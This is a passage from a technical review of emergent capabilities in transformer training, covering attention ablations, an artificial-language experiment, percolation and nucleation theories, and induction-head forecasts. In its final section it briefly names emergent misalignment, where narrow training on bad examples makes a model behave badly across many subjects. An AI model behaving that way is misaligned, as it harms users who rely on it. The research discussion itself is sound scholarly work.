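In experiments on artificial tasks, researchers can supply the correct attention pattern while a model is still learning. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a transformer with one layer and one head to add neighbouring numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 17. For example, given 3, 5 and 16, it had to answer 3, 8 and 4, copying the first number. The loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly. The share of attention on the relevant numbers rose more gradually and was already rising during the plateau.

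Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the relevant numbers by a constant c. The model learned sooner with c = 10 and took much longer with c = 0.5 or 0.2. In another experiment, they took the embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) and the attention weights from a trained model, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from scratch. The plateau almost disappeared, but it remained when they instead supplied a trained feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, or trained embeddings without the attention weights. These controls show that the benefit does not come from just any trained part.

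Baherwani and colleagues did something similar with two artificial tasks by raising the scores from which the model computes its attention weights. On one of them, the task with 16 output bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps when each output depended on eight input bits instead of three. With the added attention, it learned this version in under 1,000 steps.

The other task used cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Longer rows made the plateaus longer, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the added attention, the plateau lasted about 100 steps however long the row was. This is stronger evidence than faster learning alone, because the added attention removed the effect of row length, which had made the task hard. Changing the number of rules or colours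 mostly left the plateau's length unchanged.

A test with invented biographies comes closer to ordinary language. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 44 million parameters to recall details such as a person's birthplace and employer. They then trained new models from scratch, each using the attention patterns from one checkpoint of the first model. Patterns from after the first model's plateau eliminated the plateau in the new model. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 made learning slower than patterns from an untrained model did, probably because they focused on the type of fact instead of the person's name. Whether trained attention helps therefore depends on what it focuses on.

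Baherwani and colleagues have only a preliminary result for real text. They trained models with 160 million parameters on nested brackets or cellular automata before training them on ordinary text. The ability to complete a repeated word tended to appear earlier, even counting the extra training, but the ability to continue a numbered list did not consistently do so. They used only four seeds, and the artificial data could have taught the models several things, so the result does not show which structure helped.

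### What kind of bottleneck attention is

Attention may be the slowest part to learn without being the only obstacle. Singh and colleagues showed this with a two-layer transformer that had to match an image to an earlier one and output the earlier image's label. They identified three parts of the mechanism, which carry information forward from the previous token, find the match, and copy the label. They then trained the model with parts of the mechanism held in their finished state throughout. When they supplied perfect attention to the previous token, the loss still dropped suddenly, much as before. Supplying the whole first-layer mechanism shortened the drop from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. The loss fell smoothly only when they supplied two of the three parts.

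A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, each between 0 and 1, and let the task need all of them:

loss = ½(1 − abc)²

Training then increases a at a rate proportional to bc(1 − abc). If all three strengths are 0.1, this expression is about 0.01. It rises to about 0.1 if c is 1, and to 0.9 if b and c are both 1. Each part strengthens slowly while the others are weak, so supplying one may speed up learning without removing the plateau. A small effect in the supplying test therefore does not show that the structure is unnecessary.

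Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found a similar dependence in a model that had to pick out one relevant token and transform it. At first, the attention weights received no useful training signal, because the weights that transform the token had not begun to learn. Those weights learned slowly, because attention was spread evenly over all the tokens. As each set of weights improved, the other learned faster, and the loss fell abruptly.

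The artificial tasks give strong evidence that attention determines when the loss drops, because researchers changed the attention and the timing changed with it. The Pythia experiments support a narrower claim, that shortly before a jump the model can already do much of the task if it receives the right attention patterns. These experiments cover elementary tasks and models with fewer than one billion parameters. The artificial tasks of Baherwani and colleagues also used attention patterns based on fixed positions, whereas heads that process language often have to choose tokens by their content.

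There is also little evidence that one structure drives gains on several tasks, as the three criteria together require. Chen and colleagues come closest to showing this, because BLiMP covers many grammatical phenomena. For Pythia, a researcher could select heads using string-copying prompts, then patch the same heads on word-completion prompts, which should also need copying, and on factual questions where the model's answers improved over the same period. If copying is the shared structure, patching should improve word completion far more than the factual answers.

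Changing the training data could test the same idea during learning. *Patterning* (2026) describes how reweighting selected text made the induction circuit form earlier or later in a small language model. If a capability depends on that circuit, it should appear earlier when the circuit forms earlier and later when the circuit forms later, while the timing of unrelated capabilities should not change.

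## The first full test: a small model learning an artificial language

Researchers can link a capability to a structure more easily when they have built the structure into the data themselves. To try out all three criteria together, Lubana and colleagues invented a language with two sets of rules and trained a small transformer on it from scratch. They then measured when the model learned each set of rules and when it got better at tasks that use the language.

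### The language

A grammar determines word order, and type constraints determine which words may appear together. In English terms, "the tall telephone walked to the library" obeys the grammar but breaks the type constraints, because telephones do not walk.

The grammar is probabilistic. It builds a sentence by replacing general symbols with more specific ones, choosing between the possible replacements at fixed odds. Every sentence has a subject phrase and a verb phrase, and the verb phrase takes one of three forms:

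- a linking verb and a descriptor, as in "is tall" (40%)
- a verb, a preposition and an object, as in "walked to the library" (40%)
- two verb phrases with a conjunction between them (20%)

Joined phrases can contain further joined phrases, so Lubana and colleagues capped sentence length at 75 tokens. The words are numbered labels. One sentence reads "eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496", which consists of an adjective, a subject, a linking verb, a second adjective and a descriptor, in that order.

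The type constraints divide 900 entities (the subjects and objects) and 18,000 properties into 10 classes, which stand for categories such as humans. Each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, and every property in a class is valid for every entity in it, which makes 1,620,000 valid pairs in total. The training sentences use only 15% of these pairs, chosen at random. This leaves 243,000 linked pairs, or about 270 properties per entity.

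A model can learn the linked pairs one at a time, but it can recognise the other 85% as valid only by working out the classes. The data contain a clue to the classes, because two entities in the same class have about 40 linked properties in common (1,800 × 0.15²), while two in different classes have none.

### The model and its tasks

The transformer has two blocks with two attention heads each, and represents every token by 128 numbers. It trained for up to 100,000 steps on 128 new sentences per step, or 12.8 million sentences in a full run. The training data mixed three tasks:

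- **Free generation (80%):** produce any valid sentence.
- **Unscrambling (10%):** put the shuffled words of a sentence back in order.
- **Conditional generation (10%):** write a valid sentence that contains certain given words.

Lubana and colleagues used free generation to measure what the model had learned about the language. A parser, which analyses sentences by the rules of the grammar, checked whether each sentence was grammatical. A relative check tested whether the subject, verb and object fitted together, and a descriptive check tested whether each descriptor was valid for its entity. The scores on these three checks are the experiment's order parameters.

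For unscrambling, the researchers recorded exact match and per-token accuracy (the share of words in the right position). For conditional generation, they recorded the share of the given words that appeared in the model's sentence. They averaged the results over 1,000 test samples and three seeds.

### Three phases of learning

| Approximate step | Rules the model learns | Free generation | Unscrambling and conditional generation |
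|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Grammar | Sentences start to be grammatical | Per-token accuracy in unscrambling starts to rise, but performance on both tasks is still poor |
| 1,000 | Relative constraints | The relative check goes from near 0% to near 100% | Both tasks improve suddenly after a short delay |
| 10,000 | Descriptive constraints | The descriptive check starts to climb from about 15% and reaches 30 to 35% | Both tasks start a steady climb after a short delay |

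The model took longer to learn the grammar than the first row suggests. The share of grammatical sentences started to rise at about step 100 but reached its maximum, between 90% and 95%, only at about step 1,000. The relative check jumped at that point, and the loss on all three tasks fell. The descriptive check rose too, but only to slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

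The size of the vocabulary probably explains why the relative constraints came first. The language has 200 verbs and 18,000 properties, but the grammar produces verbs and descriptors equally often. By step 1,000, the model had seen each verb about 400 times and each descriptor about five times.

Lubana and colleagues measured unscrambling accuracy separately for relative sentences, which connect a subject to an object through a verb, and for descriptive sentences. The gain after step 1,000 came from relative sentences. Accuracy on descriptive sentences started to rise only in the last phase.

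They separated descriptive from relative sentences by length. About 94% of sentences with at most six tokens are descriptive, and about 85% of those with seven to nine tokens are relative. Length alone can't explain the result, because one would expect a model to unscramble short sentences first, and this model unscrambled the longer ones first.

### Did the model memorise pairs or learn the classes?

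Lubana and colleagues argue that a model could not have reached 30 to 35% on the descriptive check by memorising pairs. They estimate the best score that memorising allows as

accuracy = 0.1 + f × min(1, 0.25·B·t·C / (E·K·R·f))

Here B is the number of sentences per step, t is the number of steps, and C, E and K are the numbers of classes, entities and properties. The share of valid pairs that are linked, f, is 0.15. R is the number of times the model must see a pair to learn it, which they assume is four. The 0.25 is their estimate of the share of sentences that are descriptive, and the 0.1 stands for lucky guesses. Both published versions have "max" where the formula needs "min". This must be a slip, because with "max" the limit would be 25% at the first step and would later grow past 100%.

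By step 10,000, the model has seen 1.28 million sentences, about 320,000 of them descriptive. At four sightings per pair, it can have learned at most 80,000 pairs. This is 5% of all valid pairs, so the limit is 10% + 5% = 15%, about the score Lubana and colleagues observed. From about step 30,000, the model could know every linked pair, and the limit stays at 10% + 15% = 25%. Lubana and colleagues put the maximum at 20%, which does not follow from their formula. By this argument, a score above 30% means the model also uses pairs it has never seen.

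The match at 15% is weak evidence because it depends on two estimates, 0.25 descriptors per sentence and four sightings. Under the published grammar, at least 40% of sentences contain a descriptor, and the average is two-thirds of a descriptor per sentence. Using this average instead of 0.25 gives a limit of 23% at step 10,000. The later limit of 25% does not depend on either estimate.

A more serious problem is that the formula gives the score of a model that has to judge valid pairs picked at random, whereas in the descriptive check the model generates the pairs itself. It can therefore get a perfect score by using only pairs it has memorised. Even partial memorisation would be enough. If the model uses a memorised descriptor 26% of the time and otherwise picks any of the 18,000 at random, its score is 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.1, or about 33%, although it has learned nothing about classes.

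Lubana and colleagues also measured the average probability that the model assigns to a valid descriptor, but this measure has the same weakness. A model that has learned the class and spreads its probability equally assigns 1/1,800 to each of the 1,800 descriptors. A model that has memorised an entity's 270 linked descriptors assigns 1/270 to each of those and 0 to the rest of the class, so its average over the class is also 1/1,800.

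A different experiment, in the appendix of the 2024 preprint, is better evidence of generalisation. Lubana and colleagues compared the model's loss on four kinds of sentence:

- sentences with linked pairs, as in training
- sentences with any valid pairs, most of which never occur in training
- grammatical sentences that break the type constraints
- sentences with their words shuffled, which breaks the grammar

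While the model was learning the grammar, its loss fell on all grammatical sentences, including those that broke the type constraints. Later, the loss suddenly fell further on both kinds of valid sentence and rose steeply on those that broke the constraints. The loss on linked pairs was very slightly lower than on valid pairs in general.

Memorisation does not easily explain this small difference. For the partial memoriser described above, the loss on a descriptor would be about 6.9 for linked pairs and 9.6 for random valid pairs. For a model that had learned the classes and also scored 33%, it would be about 8.6 for both. The experiment is not conclusive, because the researchers measured the loss on whole sentences, in which most words are not descriptors. The steep rise on sentences that break the type constraints could also come mainly from verbs. Measuring the loss on descriptors alone,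 for linked and unlinked pairs, would settle whether the model had memorised pairs or learned the classes.

### Other versions of the language

The model learned in the same order with 1,800 entities instead of 900, with two classes instead of ten, and with between 14,800 and 38,800 properties. In each case, it learned the grammar first, then the relative constraints, then the descriptive constraints. The pattern was less clear with two classes. This is unsurprising, because guessing then gives 50% on the descriptive check, which leaves less room for improvement.

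Lubana and colleagues tested conditional generation less thoroughly. Including it lengthened a run from 12 hours to about four days, so they repeated it only once, with 27,600 properties. Computer failures also ended some runs early, and the researchers left out those that had not got far enough.

Lubana and colleagues also checked whether the jumps depended on all-or-nothing scoring. In unscrambling, per-token accuracy rose visibly when the model learned the grammar. It rose again when the model learned the type constraints, but so slightly that they could see the change only by enlarging the plot. They suggest that a metric that ignores a task's structure may barely register a sudden improvement. That may be true, but then the size of the jump in exact match is a poor measure of how much the model changed. The loss on each task is more convincing evidence, because it is continuous and also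 fell at about the same time.

### Which improvements were sudden?

The relative constraints clearly meet the sudden-improvement criterion. The score on the relative check rose from almost nothing to almost perfect at about step 1,000, with similar timing in all three runs. Because the check is all-or-nothing, a model that matched the verb to the subject but not to the object would fail it, so the score alone could make gradual improvement look sudden. But the loss on free generation also fell sharply at the same point.

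The curve for the descriptive constraints bends but does not jump. After about step 10,000, the score grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and even its highest value is far from perfect. This result fails a literal reading of the 2025 wording but could pass a reading that also accepts a sharp change of slope.

But even the change of slope may be due in large part to the logarithmic axis. Suppose the score was 11% at step 1,000, 15% at step 10,000 and 33% at step 100,000, which roughly fits the published description. If it rose evenly between the first two points, it gained about 0.4 percentage points per 1,000 steps before the bend. Logarithmic growth from 15% to 33% would start at about 0.8 points per 1,000 steps. On an ordinary axis, the slope would therefore only double at the bend, then fall back to its old value by step 20,000. If the score stayed flat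 until just before step 10,000, the bend would be much sharper. Plotting the individual runs on an ordinary axis and comparing them with a smooth curve would show which of these happened.

### Did several tasks improve together?

Unscrambling and conditional generation both improved soon after the model learned the relative constraints, so the experiment meets the simultaneous-gains criterion on a generous reading. Lubana and colleagues describe the delays as slight but give no figures and set no limit on them in advance. On a logarithmic axis, a delay of 200 steps after step 1,000 would look small, although it is a fifth of the training up to that point.

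The evidence also comes from only two related tasks. They use the same sentences and vocabulary, and one model learned both at once, along with free generation. Unscrambling counts as one task even though it has several scores. There was no control task that needed neither set of rules, such as copying a random string of the language's words.

The descriptive sentences serve as a partial control. If the whole model had improved at about step 1,000, its accuracy at unscrambling should have risen on both descriptive and relative sentences. It rose only on the relative ones, which is good evidence that the gain was specific, although the two kinds of sentence also differ in how rare their words are.

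The main score for conditional generation counts how many of the given words appear in the answer, so a model could get full marks by listing those words in any order. A jump in this score therefore shows that the model has started to copy the words, but not that it can combine them into a valid sentence. To show that the task depends on the language's rules, a researcher would also need to check whether the answers follow those rules.

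### Do the tasks need the structure?

Lubana and colleagues wrote the language's rules, so unlike researchers studying real language models, they did not have to guess the structure after seeing which scores jumped. They also measured the structure from free generation, so their measures do not reuse the scores for unscrambling or conditional generation. The relative check rises shortly before the tasks improve, as the 2025 wording of the structure criterion requires.

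It is much less clear whether the type constraints are why performance on the tasks improves. Lubana and colleagues expect a model that has learned which properties go with which entities to unscramble better, because fewer next words are possible. But in unscrambling, the model is given the words, and every word belongs to one part of speech. In the published example, the words are a linking verb, a subject, a descriptor, an adjective of the kind that describes entities and one of the kind that modifies descriptors. The grammar allows only one order for these five words, so a model could unscramble them without having learned whether the descriptor is valid for the subject.

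The same is true of simple relative sentences. Subjects and objects are different words in this language, so the grammar determines where each goes. If a sentence has two adjectives that describe entities, the grammar does not determine which adjective goes with which entity. The type constraints don't either, because they allow any such adjective with any entity. They help only in more complicated sentences, for example when two verbs each have an object and the model must match each object to its verb. Most of the sentences that Lubana and colleagues used to separate relative from descriptive accuracy are too short to include such cases.

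Word frequency could explain the timing instead. To unscramble a sentence, the model must know each word's part of speech and be able to copy the word into its answer. It would learn to do this early for 200 common verbs and late for 18,000 rare descriptors, and it would learn the type constraints in the same order for the same reason. The two improvements would then come close together without one causing the other.

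The researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the model scrambled sentences in which the descriptor comes from the wrong class. If accuracy on these sentences rises as early and as far as it does on valid ones, the model does not need the type constraints for this task. If accuracy stays low, the type constraints are probably helping.

The case for grammar is stronger, because putting words in grammatical order requires some knowledge of the grammar. Per-token accuracy and the share of grammatical sentences started to rise at the same time. Exact match stayed poor until about step 1,000, when the model had learned nearly all of the grammar. The relative constraints also appeared at that point, so the grammar alone might account for the jump in unscrambling relative sentences.

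### What happened inside the model?

Lubana and colleagues inspected the model's attention patterns but did not use them as an order parameter. Every 1,000 steps, they averaged the patterns over 100 descriptive or relative sentences with the same grammatical form. They published the patterns from steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000.

By step 1,000, attention had become concentrated on a few words. This is consistent with the model learning grammar, but attention was not measured between steps 0 and 1,000, so it is unclear whether it changed near step 100, when the first grammatical sentences appeared. In relative sentences, objects came to attend strongly to the verbs before them, which is a plausible way to choose an object that fits the verb. This pattern changed little after about step 5,000.

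The match is poorer for the descriptive constraints. In descriptive sentences, attention from the linking verb and the descriptor to the subject began to increase substantially only after step 30,000. Lubana and colleagues regard this as the range where the other scores change, but the score on the descriptive check had started to rise at about step 10,000. The attention may have strengthened in response to something the model had already learned another way.

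Measuring a structure through a model's outputs can also make it seem to emerge later than it did. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, 2024) studies generative models trained on other artificial data. Changing the models' internal activity showed that they could manipulate a concept before ordinary prompts could bring out this ability. If the same happens in the artificial language, the model may represent the classes well before the sentences it generates follow them. A researcher could test this by checking whether the model's internal vectors for two entities of the same class become more similar before step 10,000.

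Having only three seeds is another limit. The runs mostly changed at similar times, which makes the averaged curves easier to trust but leaves almost no variation in timing for testing whether the structure and the task scores are connected.

The experiment therefore satisfies the 2025 wording of the structure criterion for the relative constraints, but not the stricter 2024 wording. Lubana and colleagues changed the data, but they did not block the learning of any rule, supply one early or patch the model's attention. Increasing the number of descriptive properties did not change when the model learned the grammar and the relative constraints, but it delayed both the descriptive check and the unscrambling of descriptive sentences, by different factors.

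## Predicting when the capability will appear

When Lubana and colleagues gave their artificial language more descriptive properties, the model took longer to learn which properties go with which entities. If the model learns this by discovering the classes, a theory of how much data it needs to discover them should predict the delay. The main practical promise of the structure criterion is that a researcher who knows what a model has to learn may be able to work out in advance how many examples that takes. Extending a learning curve without this knowledge fails where a new capability begins.

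Lubana and colleagues do this with percolation theory, which describes how small clusters join into one large cluster as a network gains random links.

### Inferring pairs that never occur in training

In their model of learning, every entity and every property is a node, and an entity and a property become linked when a training sentence contains both. Their example has three entities and three properties, with 1 for a link and 0 for no link:

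| | Walk | Stoic | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No sentence describes a lawyer as stoic. But men and lawyers both walk, and men can be stoic, so a learner could guess that lawyers can be stoic too. This guess follows a path of three links, from Lawyer to Walk to Man to Stoic.

Matrix multiplication counts such paths. If D is the table above and Dᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, DDᵀ gives the number of properties that each pair of entities shares. Man and Lawyer share one, and Telephone shares none with either. Multiplying by D again gives DDᵀD, the number of three-link paths, including those that double back:

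| | Walk | Stoic | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Lawyer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entry for Lawyer and Stoic has changed from 0 to 1. The entry for Lawyer and Ring is still 0, and more multiplications by DDᵀ won't change it, because no path connects them. After n multiplications, the non-zero entries are those for pairs connected by a path of at most 2n + 1 links. A learner that could follow paths of any length would accept all pairs within a cluster and no others.

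### The threshold

How much such a learner can infer depends on the size of the clusters. Suppose there are |E| entities and |K| properties, and each possible link between an entity and a property is present with probability p. A link from an entity leads to a property with about p|E| other links, and each of the entities at their far ends has about p|K| further links. One round trip therefore multiplies the number of links by about p²|E||K|.

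If this number is below 1, the chain soon dies out and all clusters stay small. If it is above 1, the chain can keep growing until one cluster contains a sizeable share of the network. The threshold is the value of p at which the number is exactly 1:

p_c ≈ 1/√(|E||K|)

Since there are |E||K| possible links, the network has about √(|E||K|) links at that point. The argument assumes that branches of the chain do not meet, which is nearly true while the clusters are small.

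A second calculation gives the size of the large cluster above the threshold. Let s be the share of entities in it and t the share of properties. An entity is outside the cluster only if none of its links leads to a property inside it, and the same holds for properties, so

s = 1 − exp(−p|K|t) and t = 1 − exp(−p|E|s)

Just above the threshold, the solution is approximately

s ≈ 4/(1 + √(|E|/|K|)) × (p − p_c)/p_c

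The cluster therefore starts at size zero and grows in proportion to the excess over p_c, so the transition is continuous, with an exponent β of 1. Lubana and colleagues add that β can exceed 1 when a few nodes have far more links than the rest. The cluster would then grow more slowly at first, which could matter for natural language, where some words are far more common than others.

### Testing the predicted delay

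Each training step uses about the same number of entity–property pairs. If the model starts to generalise at the percolation threshold, the step at which it does so should be proportional to √|K| for a fixed number of entities. A model that only memorised pairs would need a number of steps proportional to |K| to learn a given share of them.

Lubana and colleagues trained models on languages with 14,800 to 38,800 properties, in increments of 1,600. They then plotted the scores against the number of steps divided by |K|^α and looked for the exponent α at which the curves changed direction at the same place. For example, if quadrupling the number of properties moves the change from step 10,000 to step 20,000, an exponent of 0.5 lines the curves up. The exponents they settled on were:

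| Measure | 900 entities | 1,800 entities |
|---|---|---|
| Free generation: descriptive check | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Free generation: relative check | No delay | No delay |
| Unscrambling: how highly the model ranks valid descriptors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unscrambling: accuracy | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Unscrambling: loss on the correct sentence | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The descriptive check agrees with the prediction, and the relative check, which does not involve descriptors, shows no delay, as expected. But the largest language has only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest. Over that range, an exponent of 0.5 means a 1.6-fold delay and an exponent of 1 means a 2.6-fold delay. On a logarithmic axis running from step 100 to step 100,000, the two delays are only 7% of the axis apart. Lubana and colleagues judged the match from the plots and gave no margins of error. They also had to rescale the curves for the average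 probability of a valid descriptor vertically. For that measure, any exponent between 0.5 and 1.0 seemed plausible, although the transition points lined up better at 0.5.

The exponent of 0.5 also assumes that the learner can follow paths of any length. Lubana and colleagues estimate how many properties a learner can reach from one entity in n multiplications. Their estimate implies that a learner limited to n multiplications needs a number of links proportional to |K| raised to the power (n + 1)/(2n + 1) to reach a fixed share of a class. This exponent is 1 for pure memorisation, 2/3 for a single multiplication and 3/5 for two, which gives delays of 2.6-fold, 1.9-fold and 1.8-fold, compared with 1.6-fold for unlimited paths. A comparison by eye might rule out memorisation, but it can hardly distinguish the other three cases. In a language with 100 times as many properties as the smallest,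 the predicted delays would be 10-fold for unlimited paths and 22-fold for a single multiplication.

Even a precise exponent of 0.5 would not distinguish percolation from other explanations. Lubana and colleagues mention a related problem, detecting hidden groups of nodes in a random network, where the amount of data needed scales in the same way. Their paper also presents the delay first and then the theory as an explanation of it, so they probably did not predict the exponent before measuring the delay.

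Unscrambling accuracy does not fit the theory. An exponent of 1.5 means a 4.2-fold delay over the range tested, and an exponent of 2 means a 6.9-fold delay. The rescaling method does not seem to be the cause of the mismatch, because a separate analysis gave an exponent of 1.4 by fitting two straight lines to each accuracy curve and taking the point where they meet. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation but suggest that the model may also have to learn other mechanisms for this task.

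The mismatch weakens the claim that learning the classes is what limits unscrambling. If learning the classes were the last obstacle, unscrambling accuracy should shift by the same factor as the descriptive check, but the gap between them widens as the language grows. Word frequency does not fully explain the delay either, because the number of steps needed to see each descriptor a fixed number of times grows only in proportion to |K|.

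The theory also predicts that doubling the number of entities will, by itself, delay the descriptive check by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. The same experiments could test this. Lubana and colleagues report that the exponent for |K| stayed at 0.5 with 1,800 entities, but they do not compare the transition points at 900 and 1,800.

### Where the threshold lies

Ideally, a theory of the transition should also predict where it occurs. Lubana and colleagues do not calculate this, but their published settings are enough to estimate it. With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is √(900 × 18,000), or about 4,025 links. Dividing the entities and properties into ten classes does not change the total, because each class needs √(90 × 1,800), or about 402.5 links.

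Lubana and colleagues' estimate of the share of descriptive sentences implies about 32 pairs per step, so the network passes the threshold near step 126. The trend in the descriptive check's results changes near step 10,000, after about 80 times as many steps. At step 126, the network is only beginning to produce grammatical sentences.

One possible reason is that the model needs to see a pair several times before it registers the link. Elsewhere in the paper, Lubana and colleagues assume four sightings. The training data contain 243,000 different pairs, so after λ sightings per pair on average, the share seen at least four times is

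1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6)

This share has to reach 4,025/243,000, or 1.7%, which happens at λ ≈ 0.96. At 32 sightings per step, λ reaches that value around step 7,300, close to the observed change.

But this change makes the previously correct prediction wrong. A language with more properties has more pairs, so any one pair is seen again less often. Repeating the calculation for slightly larger languages gives an exponent of about 0.85 instead of 0.5, and a delay of about 2.3-fold over the range tested. We could instead suppose that each sighting has a 1 in 80 chance of registering. This puts the threshold near step 10,000 and leaves the exponent at about 0.5, but we would be choosing 1 in 80 only because it gives the right answer.

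The percolation model therefore predicts how the transition point shifts between languages, but not the point itself. A researcher who has measured it for one language can estimate it for another. If the change comes at step 10,000 with 18,000 properties, it should come near step 14,700 with 38,800.

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a rival model that also needs one measurement but then predicts whole learning curves. It represents the strength of each skill as a product ab of two parameters in successive layers, which speed up each other's growth. If S is the product's final value, q₀ its starting value and f a measure of how often the skill occurs in the data, then after training time τ

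ab/S = 1/(1 + (S/q₀ − 1)e^(−2Sfτ))

A skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn. The researchers tested this formula on a small two-layer network learning parity problems of different frequencies, a task much like the one Michaud and colleagues used. After calibrating the formula on the first skill, they could accurately predict when the network would learn several others. The formula requires a list of separate skills and their frequencies, which nobody has for natural language.

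### A predicted transition without a jump

Because percolation is a continuous transition, it fails a literal reading of the 2025 definition, even where the percolation model works. Solving the two equations for s and t shows how gradual the change is in the artificial language:

| Number of links, relative to the threshold | Entities in the large cluster | Properties in the large cluster | Valid pairs within the cluster |
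|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.01 | 3% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 1.1 | 28% | 7% | 2% |
| 2 | 96% | 35% | 33% |
| 10 | 100% | 89% | 89% |

These figures are for very large classes. With only 90 entities in each class, the start would be blurred as well.

The last column matters most for the capability because it gives the share of valid pairs that the learner could infer. It is the product of the two shares before it, which each grow in proportion to the excess over the threshold. The product therefore grows with the square of the excess and has no jump or kink at the threshold. Its growth could still count as sudden under a looser definition, since the share rises from 0% to 33% while the number of links only doubles.

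The scores that Lubana and colleagues measured rise much more slowly than percolation predicts. If the threshold is at step 10,000 and links keep accumulating at the same rate, there are ten times the threshold number of links by step 100,000, and a learner could infer 89% of valid pairs. The model scored only 30 to 35% on the descriptive check. The score does not directly measure the cluster, and the model may be unable to follow long paths, but percolation does not explain the shape of the curve without further assumptions.

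### Forecasts for natural-language models

In 2024 and again in 2025, Lubana and colleagues proposed testing their approach on the Pythia checkpoints, but nobody seems to have published a percolation forecast for a model trained on natural text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, still presents percolation as a solvable toy model. A forecast would first require deciding what the nodes and links are, which is hard in ordinary English because classes overlap and the list of valid pairs has no clear end.

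Other theories of phase transitions have reached real models. The most ambitious forecast comes from Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, who compares the formation of a circuit to nucleation. Water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a small crystal forms by chance and spreads. In Dong's theory, a circuit likewise forms when its last missing parts happen to align at the same time:

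rate = sites × attempts × drive × e^(−βm) − destruction

Here m is the number of missing parts, β is a constant that measures how much each missing part slows formation, and the drive depends on how much of the training data rewards the circuit. Unlike percolation, nucleation belongs to the theory of discontinuous transitions.

Dong fitted the constants on five Pythia models and used them unchanged to estimate when induction heads would appear in six other models. The estimates were based on an early sign of the capability, how strongly the best head attended to the previous token, measured while the capability was still flat. The median error was 5%. Other definitions of when the heads appear gave errors of 4.4% to 13%. Estimates based on 200 randomly chosen heads were off by 42.5%, no better than guessing. In a separate experiment, Dong added passages of repeated tokens to the training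 text at a chosen step. The capability appeared in all 10 runs in which the share of such passages was above a certain level, and in none of the 12 runs below it.

Freezing the constants makes this a real test, even though the six models had finished training long before. The dates are less exact than a 5% error suggests, because the early Pythia checkpoints are up to a factor of two apart and Dong interpolated between them. The forecasts also cover only a simple mechanism in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and Dong already knew that attention to the previous token is part of that mechanism.

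The forecast's accuracy is poor evidence for nucleation. If the wait for a chance event made up most of the time before a capability appeared, even someone who knew the exact rate would predict that time to within 5% in less than 4% of cases. The random part of the wait in these models must therefore be short compared with the rest. Dong's estimate of β, about 0.23 for the real models, supports this. It means that each missing part lengthens the wait by only about 26%, whereas in the artificial tasks each one multiplies it nearly sixfold or more. The forecast may work mainly because one part of the mechanism reliably precedes another.

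An ordinary regression also does well for induction heads. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives the number of training steps before they start to form as

steps ≈ 574,000/(B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences per step and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Model size made no significant difference. Doubling B reduces the number of steps by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The correlation is flattering, because both counts increase with B and C, and the number of tokens per step varied from about 500 to 2 million. The equation can still give a date before training starts, which Dong's method cannot do. It does so without any theory of a phase transition, and it says nothing about other capabilities.

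For Pythia, which trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the equation predicts that the capability will appear near step 390. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, found an abrupt change in Pythia-1.4B between steps 256 and 512. They measured how easily documents can be distinguished by the model's internal representations, and how many directions those representations vary in within a document. Between those two checkpoints, the share of deep-layer representations in the region typical of trained models jumped from almost zero to a large majority.

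Song and colleagues measured this transition only after it had happened. They defined the region by where trained models end up, so some move into it was inevitable, but it did not have to be abrupt. The untrained network was also inside the region, so they needed a second measure to distinguish it from a trained one, and they used how representations moved from layer to layer. They compare the transition to the formation of induction heads but do not test whether the two occur together across runs.

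A forecast also need not assume a phase transition. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes fitting a smooth curve to the probability that smaller models give the correct answer, and using it to predict the model size at which an all-or-nothing score will jump. This assumes that the scoring rule creates the jump, so a failed forecast would count against that explanation. A percolation or nucleation forecast for the same capability would have to predict the jump more accurately than this curve to show that knowing the structure helps.

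All these methods predict a single point in training at which the capability will appear. That suits induction heads, but not the capabilities whose timing Baherwani and colleagues found to vary widely between seeds. For those, a forecast based on the data and training settings can give at most a range of times and the probability that the capability will appear at all.

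## Applying the criteria to real language models

Nobody designed the structure of the text that real language models learn from, so judging whether their capabilities are emergent depends on what researchers have measured. Two cases offer enough evidence to judge each criterion. One is in-context learning, which Lubana and colleagues gave in 2024 as an example that meets their definition. They wrote that context-sensitive structures appear in the model and that several tasks improve in parallel, but they cited other papers for this instead of measuring it. The other is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on many subjects.

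### How two attention heads form an induction head

Suppose that a text contains the name "Maria Kowalski" and later the word "Maria" again. If each name is one token, a model can predict "Kowalski" with two attention heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Kowalski" now holds the information that "Maria" came just before.
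2. In a later layer, a copying head at the second "Maria" looks for a position whose preceding token was "Maria". It finds "Kowalski" and raises the probability of that token coming next.

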